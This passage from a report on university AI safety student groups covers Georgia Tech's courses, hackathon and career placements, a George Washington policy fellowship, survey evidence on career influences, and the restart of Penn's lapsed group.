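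By the end of the courses, technical cohorts had shrunk to about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts to about 85%. The organizers now suggest starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 people to finish with five or six. They did not publish retention by term, so it is unclear whether the more selective autumn intake stayed longer.

Many participants stopped doing the readings, so the organizers are considering lengthening the meetings and moving the readings back into them. They also plan to spend less time on technical papers and more on why AI safety matters, and to favour in-person cohorts, where they found it easier to keep people engaged. The overall figures do not clearly support favouring in-person cohorts. About 63% of those accepted for the policy course were online, compared with 38% for the technical course, but the policy course kept far more of its participants. However,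 the two courses differed in other ways, and the organizers may have seen differences between individual cohorts that the overall figures do not show.

### After the introductory course

Georgia Tech's organizers had more trouble with the small groups they started next, in March 2025. The groups worked through materials from ARENA, a training programme in the engineering skills needed for alignment research. Eight people had joined by the time Yixiong and Parv wrote, and most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. Online attendance was already a problem, and the organizers hoped that in-person meetings, food and bubble tea would solve it.

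A year later the organizers had dropped the groups. Of about 40 participants, only two still worked with the initiative. Some of the others may have used the training elsewhere, but the organizers concluded that students could not get through such a demanding curriculum with mentoring only on request. They replaced the curriculum with self-contained workshops of two to three hours, one of which drew 22 participants from the fellowships. The voters at OASIS had also agreed, by 6 to 2, that a group teaching this material should hold a few long sessions instead of short weekly ones.

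Mentors for research projects were scarce. In 2024–25 no Georgia Tech professor was actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR, a programme that matches students with outside mentors, filled up quickly. The organizers sorted fellowship graduates into teams and supervised the teams themselves. They expected publishable results from only two of the six projects, and both took far longer than they had hoped. Participants and supervisors said they lacked time, and the organizers noticed that it was easy to agree to a project and then do little work on it. They next had participants choose possible mentors from SPAR's list and try out ideas for a week or two, but nobody continued independently afterwards.

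An organizer at the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, was more positive. That group also had experienced organizers manage projects, usually alongside an outside mentor, and the organizer thought giving first-year students their first research experience was especially valuable. The Georgia Tech organizers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who came to them for research had never been exposed to it before. The Georgia Tech group has since turned to its own faculty, and meetings with about eight more professors led to several new projects.

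The group's hackathon track was a cheaper way to get students doing something practical. At a general AI hackathon with about 350 participants in the 2024–25 academic year, the organizers offered prizes for projects that tested AI systems for safety. Yixiong counted entries from 16 teams, or about 50 people. Six of the projects were solid. One team put models in cooperative games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and another tested how well models protected private information. Most of the other entries had little relevance to safety, since teams could enter the same project in several tracks.

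The top two teams won cash and places in the next fellowship. According to Yixiong and Parv, about half of the people who entered the track later took the fellowship or became engaged members. These entrants had already chosen to spend a weekend on AI, so they were probably easier to interest than most students. Yixiong thought a table at check-in and more organizers in the room could have doubled the number of solid projects.

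### A policy course at George Washington

The AI policy group at George Washington University, which began its programme in early 2026, distanced itself from EA in a different way. Its founder set it up within the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy club, which gave it a mailing list, some money and official status from the start. Members did not have to believe in catastrophic risk, or even that AGI was possible.

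Its main course was a writing fellowship. Participants committed to eight weekly 90-minute workshops and were to write a policy memo that a think tank might publish. Twelve signed up and five finished. Attendance was patchy, and those who came had often not done the reading or writing. Most memos covered everyday subjects such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots.

The founder was disappointed and regretted saying so little about superintelligence and existential risk. The low-key approach had attracted students interested in policy, but many finished the semester without understanding why the founder was so worried. Few could have explained basic technical terms such as RLHF. The founder doubted that the fellowship had been worth the work and recommended that the next organizers run a reading group instead.

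## Careers, closures and restarts, 2025 to 2026

The introductory courses exist mainly to bring people into AI safety work. The most detailed account of how many members go on to that work is *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, which reports more than 15 placements in what they called "an outlier year".

### Georgia Tech's placements and papers

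Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative counted 15 members who had taken up paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its organizers' previous report in 2025. Some joined research programmes, including MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and the fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. Others went into policy, through the Horizon fellowship, the American Enterprise Institute or the Georgia House of Representatives. Members also went to Meta's alignment team and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group did not say how many people went to each, or how many of the 15 had permanent jobs.

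The organizers traced three of their successes to one-to-one conversations. Yixiong, a co-director, had dinner with Parv and brought him in as an organizer over the following week. Parv later did the Astra fellowship in Berkeley and is now METR's chief of staff. Glenn Matlin, a computer science PhD student, met Yixiong and Parv to talk about his research, and they kept talking. Matlin went on to MATS and is starting an organization that will trace how training data shapes language models' personas. The third recruit, Andrew, joined through his friendship with Yixiong and a conversation over pizza with another organizer. The organizers did not say what Andrew did next.

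Matlin also gave some credit to the introductory course. According to Georgia Tech, the research he pulled together there helped him apply to MATS.

The university also reported that members had published 13 papers in two years at leading conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations. That is a lot for a student club, but many of the papers probably came out of university labs or outside programmes, since few of the projects that the organizers supervised themselves looked publishable. Matlin described the initiative as "like a third lab" and has recruited many of its undergraduates for his own projects, though some of these students might have found research work without the initiative.

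Ishan Khire came to one general meeting as a first-year student, took the six-week course, and through people he met there began working with a faculty member on predicting protein structures. It can be hard to tell whether research like this counts as AI safety. The organizers list interpretability work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, among their new faculty projects, and Khire's research may be part of that.

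### Figures from other groups

There seems to be no similar count for Berkeley, Wisconsin or Carnegie Mellon. Chin and Rodskog, who lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project to start new groups, named the groups at Berkeley, Harvard and MIT among the field's strongest sources of talent. They also called the groups at Wisconsin and Boston University strong, but gave no placement figures for any of the five. The only known careers from Wisconsin's group are those of individual leaders, such as the former director who now works at Kairos.

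Kairos's count of Pathfinder fellows covers the organizers it supports and does not show what careers their groups' members went into. Kairos also runs SPAR, a mentoring programme that had 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025. Some SPAR participants have received full-time job offers. But the programme's participants came from 55 countries, and the figures do not separate members of student groups from other participants.

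### What the placements can show

The 15 placements from Georgia Tech's group probably did not all come from the roughly 170 people it accepted into its courses in 2025–26, so they don't imply a 9% success rate. Parv and Andrew were already on the organizing team by 2025, and other placed members may also have joined in earlier years. Most participants seem to drift away long before they look for a job in the field. By the group's own figures, fewer than a fifth became engaged members in 2024–25.

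Almost all the members who completed competitive fellowships, or who seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown early interest in AI safety. The organizers concluded that they should spend their limited time on a few highly motivated people. This is sensible for busy students, but it makes the group's effect harder to judge, because students who arrive interested are also the most likely to have found MATS without the group.

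The evidence that the group changed careers is mostly personal testimony. One reader of the retrospective, for example, wrote that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to existential risk, which eventually led to research fellowships and full-time AI safety work. The applicants whom the organizers turned away when the course was full in autumn 2025 could serve as a comparison group. Following them up would show how many reached the same fellowships without the group.

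### The 2023 career survey

As broader evidence for student groups, Chin and Rodskog cited a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people working on catastrophic risks, writing that university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that 82 of the 329 respondents (25%) named a university group when asked for the four most important influences on their careers. By comparison, 20% named 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and 12% named EA conferences. Respondents wrote their own answers, which Open Philanthropy's staff sorted into categories by hand.

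The respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies, staff at research and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Such a survey can show that many people in the field once belonged to a club, but not what share of club members enter the field. Bergal, who works for the funder, also warned that the staff had found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that run recruitment programmes. She added that respondents may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind because Open Philanthropy was asking.

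The "university group" category did not separate AI safety groups from EA clubs, and most were probably EA clubs. The answers mainly reflect what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when few AI safety groups existed. Bergal thought that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through EA than directly. Open Philanthropy had also run a similar survey in 2020, and Rose (2021) reported its findings on clubs under the heading of EA groups in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*.

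Bergal added career stories from people she thought were doing important work, and acknowledged choosing them selectively. Several had been in EA clubs at Cambridge, Oxford or Queensland. Two, including a researcher at OpenAI, credited Harvard's AI safety group. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that a campus club can change a career, but weak evidence about the newer groups at places like Georgia Tech or Wisconsin.

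People in the field also disagree about which careers count as successes. In the discussion below Bergal's post, one commenter said it would be good if recent recruitment produced few new employees for AI companies. Another worried that recruits would end up making AI more capable. Someone replied, citing MATS's career data, that eight of its alumni were in safety roles for every one in capabilities. Georgia Tech's count covers only placements in AI safety, so it doesn't show how many members went on to build more powerful systems.

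### Beginners or graduate students

In 2025 Yixiong and Parv said they most wanted to reach first-year undergraduates and graduate students. First-years often have not chosen a career, and one who is convinced can help run the group for several years. Graduate students are better qualified, more reliable and more ready to apply for the jobs that organizers suggest.

Yixiong and Parv expected advanced AI to arrive soon, which weakened the case for focusing on first-years. For 2025–26, they planned to advertise less to undergraduates and spend less time training new ones, who they thought would soon learn the skills elsewhere.

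The University of Chicago organizer who favoured research projects for first-years said SPAR had become so competitive that even an impressive first-year with no research experience was unlikely to get in. A university group could give that student a first project. The organizer estimated that this might bring the student about a year closer to a job at an AI safety organization, although the whole path would still take three years or more.

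Three years would be too long if events followed *AI 2027*, which forecasts that AI will overtake human researchers in 2027. The Chicago organizer thought this much less likely than most organizers did, and admitted that this view probably influenced the argument. But the organizer also argued that student groups should plan for a longer timeline because they would have more influence in that case. Students who took the short forecasts most seriously tended to drop out of college anyway, as three at Chicago had done.

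The Georgia Tech organizers agreed that a first research project could be valuable, but wanted to keep project places for the best people and put them in highly competent teams. One organizer thought a first published paper on AI safety was what really shortened the path to a job.

The same disagreement came up in 2026 in the comments on Bergal's post. One commenter predicted that about half of the people starting AI safety work in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. For that reason, the commenter would give less priority to beginners, but accepted that this applied much less to policy and communications. Another commenter reported seeing some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved.

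These estimates differ partly because they describe different students. Chin and Rodskog were describing top talent when they wrote that it was "not uncommon" to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. The Chicago organizer was thinking of first-years who had never done research. Placement figures by year of study would show how many students of each kind a group produces.

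### A Carnegie Mellon student at a workshop

Some members first hear arguments about threats from AI in the next few years when they leave their own campus. *Are we cooked?* is a Carnegie Mellon student's diary of a three-day workshop that the MIT and Harvard groups held in late March 2026. The student's group had not talked much about these threats. At the workshop, the student spoke for the first time with people who were really part of the AI safety community.

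In one session, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience how likely AI was to kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. In many talks, speakers said AI might automate research within two or three years. The student wanted to become an academic and had expected little objection, but other participants questioned how much difference an academic could make in the time left.

The student went home taking these forecasts more seriously, but still planned to go to graduate school. The student's main complaint in the diary was that AI safety is "very much localized and hidden from the rest of the world". The student thought anyone who expected disaster within three or four years should try to convince the public and press for regulation. To the student's surprise, many of the researchers agreed, although some seemed to think regulation was unrealistic.

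This is one person's experience, written up quickly while they had a cold. But it suggests that someone can belong to a campus group and still have little connection to the field the group is meant to help them enter.

### Penn's lapse and restart

The University of Pennsylvania's group was active until late 2024 and then lapsed. In August 2026, two students about to begin their second year were restarting it and asked for volunteers in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* They had presumably arrived in 2025, after the old group stopped, so nobody could hand it over to them. They were still trying to get access to the group's email account, Slack workspace, data and page in the university's club directory.

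Penn seems to have enough interest on campus to support a group, at least now. It has an AI major, an active EA club and a research centre for safe and trustworthy AI. The centre ran its own AI safety reading group in summer 2026, though most attendees were not undergraduates. The two students did not explain why the first group ended. Open Philanthropy's stipends for undergraduate organizers ended around the same time, but there is no evidence that this was the reason.

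### Handing over a group

Every student group loses its leaders within a few years, and much of what they know can go with them. Yixiong and Parv urged organizers to write transition documents before they graduate, including step-by-step guides to recurring tasks, a directory of contacts, and longer pieces on knowledge that is hard to put in a checklist. Yixiong and Parv thought a group would probably do more good after its current leaders left than while they were there.

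Such documents might have saved Penn's new organizers from having to search for old accounts, but they help less with personal relationships. Yixiong appears in all three of Georgia Tech's stories about one-to-one conversations, and was still co-director in April 2026, as a third-year student. So the group had its best year before it had to manage without the person who did much of the recruiting.

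Georgia Tech's organizers have also tried to train their successors in person. Each semester they invite promising graduates of the introductory course to apply to join the team. Candidates now do a two-week trial, and the organizers say they learn far more about reliability and commitment from it than from an interview. Each new member then meets an experienced organizer for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Newer organizers handle jobs such as finance and event logistics while they learn about AI safety.

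Professors may give the group more continuity because they stay longer than students. At least six have verbally agreed to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of the College of Computing has given the idea the go-ahead. If the centre opens, it could keep AI safety work going at the university even when the student group has a weak year.

### The search for founders

Handover documents don't help on a campus with nobody to receive them. Chin and Rodskog started the AI Safety Seeding Initiative in July 2026 for such campuses. They estimated that, even among the top 30 American universities, about 200,000 students attend a university with no AI safety group.

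They counted groups at 37 of the top 100 universities, using a list they compiled by hand. The list does not distinguish universities whose group has closed from those that never had one. Penn was on their priority list, although its first group had been active less than two years earlier. Part of the shortage is therefore a failure to keep groups going, which finding more founders will not fix by itself.

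Chin and Rodskog look for founders on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and AI safety chat servers, and ask people in the field to refer any promising student, even if the chances seem low. Students with no interest in AI safety can help by telling friends or posting to campus mailing lists. The team holds a 20-minute call with likely founders, which requires no preparation, to assess their commitment to the cause, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. Tzu Kit Chan, one of the project's advisers, has started or mentored more than 50 groups around the world and helped start the one at Caltech.

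Chin and Rodskog announced the project on 16 July, only 12 days before the first deadline. Applications for Pathfinder's autumn round closed on 28 July, according to *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* Penn's two organizers were accepted. They thanked the initiative for pushing them to begin, and people at EA conferences for telling them to do it.

Penn was a relatively easy place to start because it had two willing students and an active EA club to recruit from. Someone who replied to their post had tried to find founders for EA groups at four other Philadelphia-area colleges and failed at all four. One of them, Swarthmore, is also on the initiative's list.
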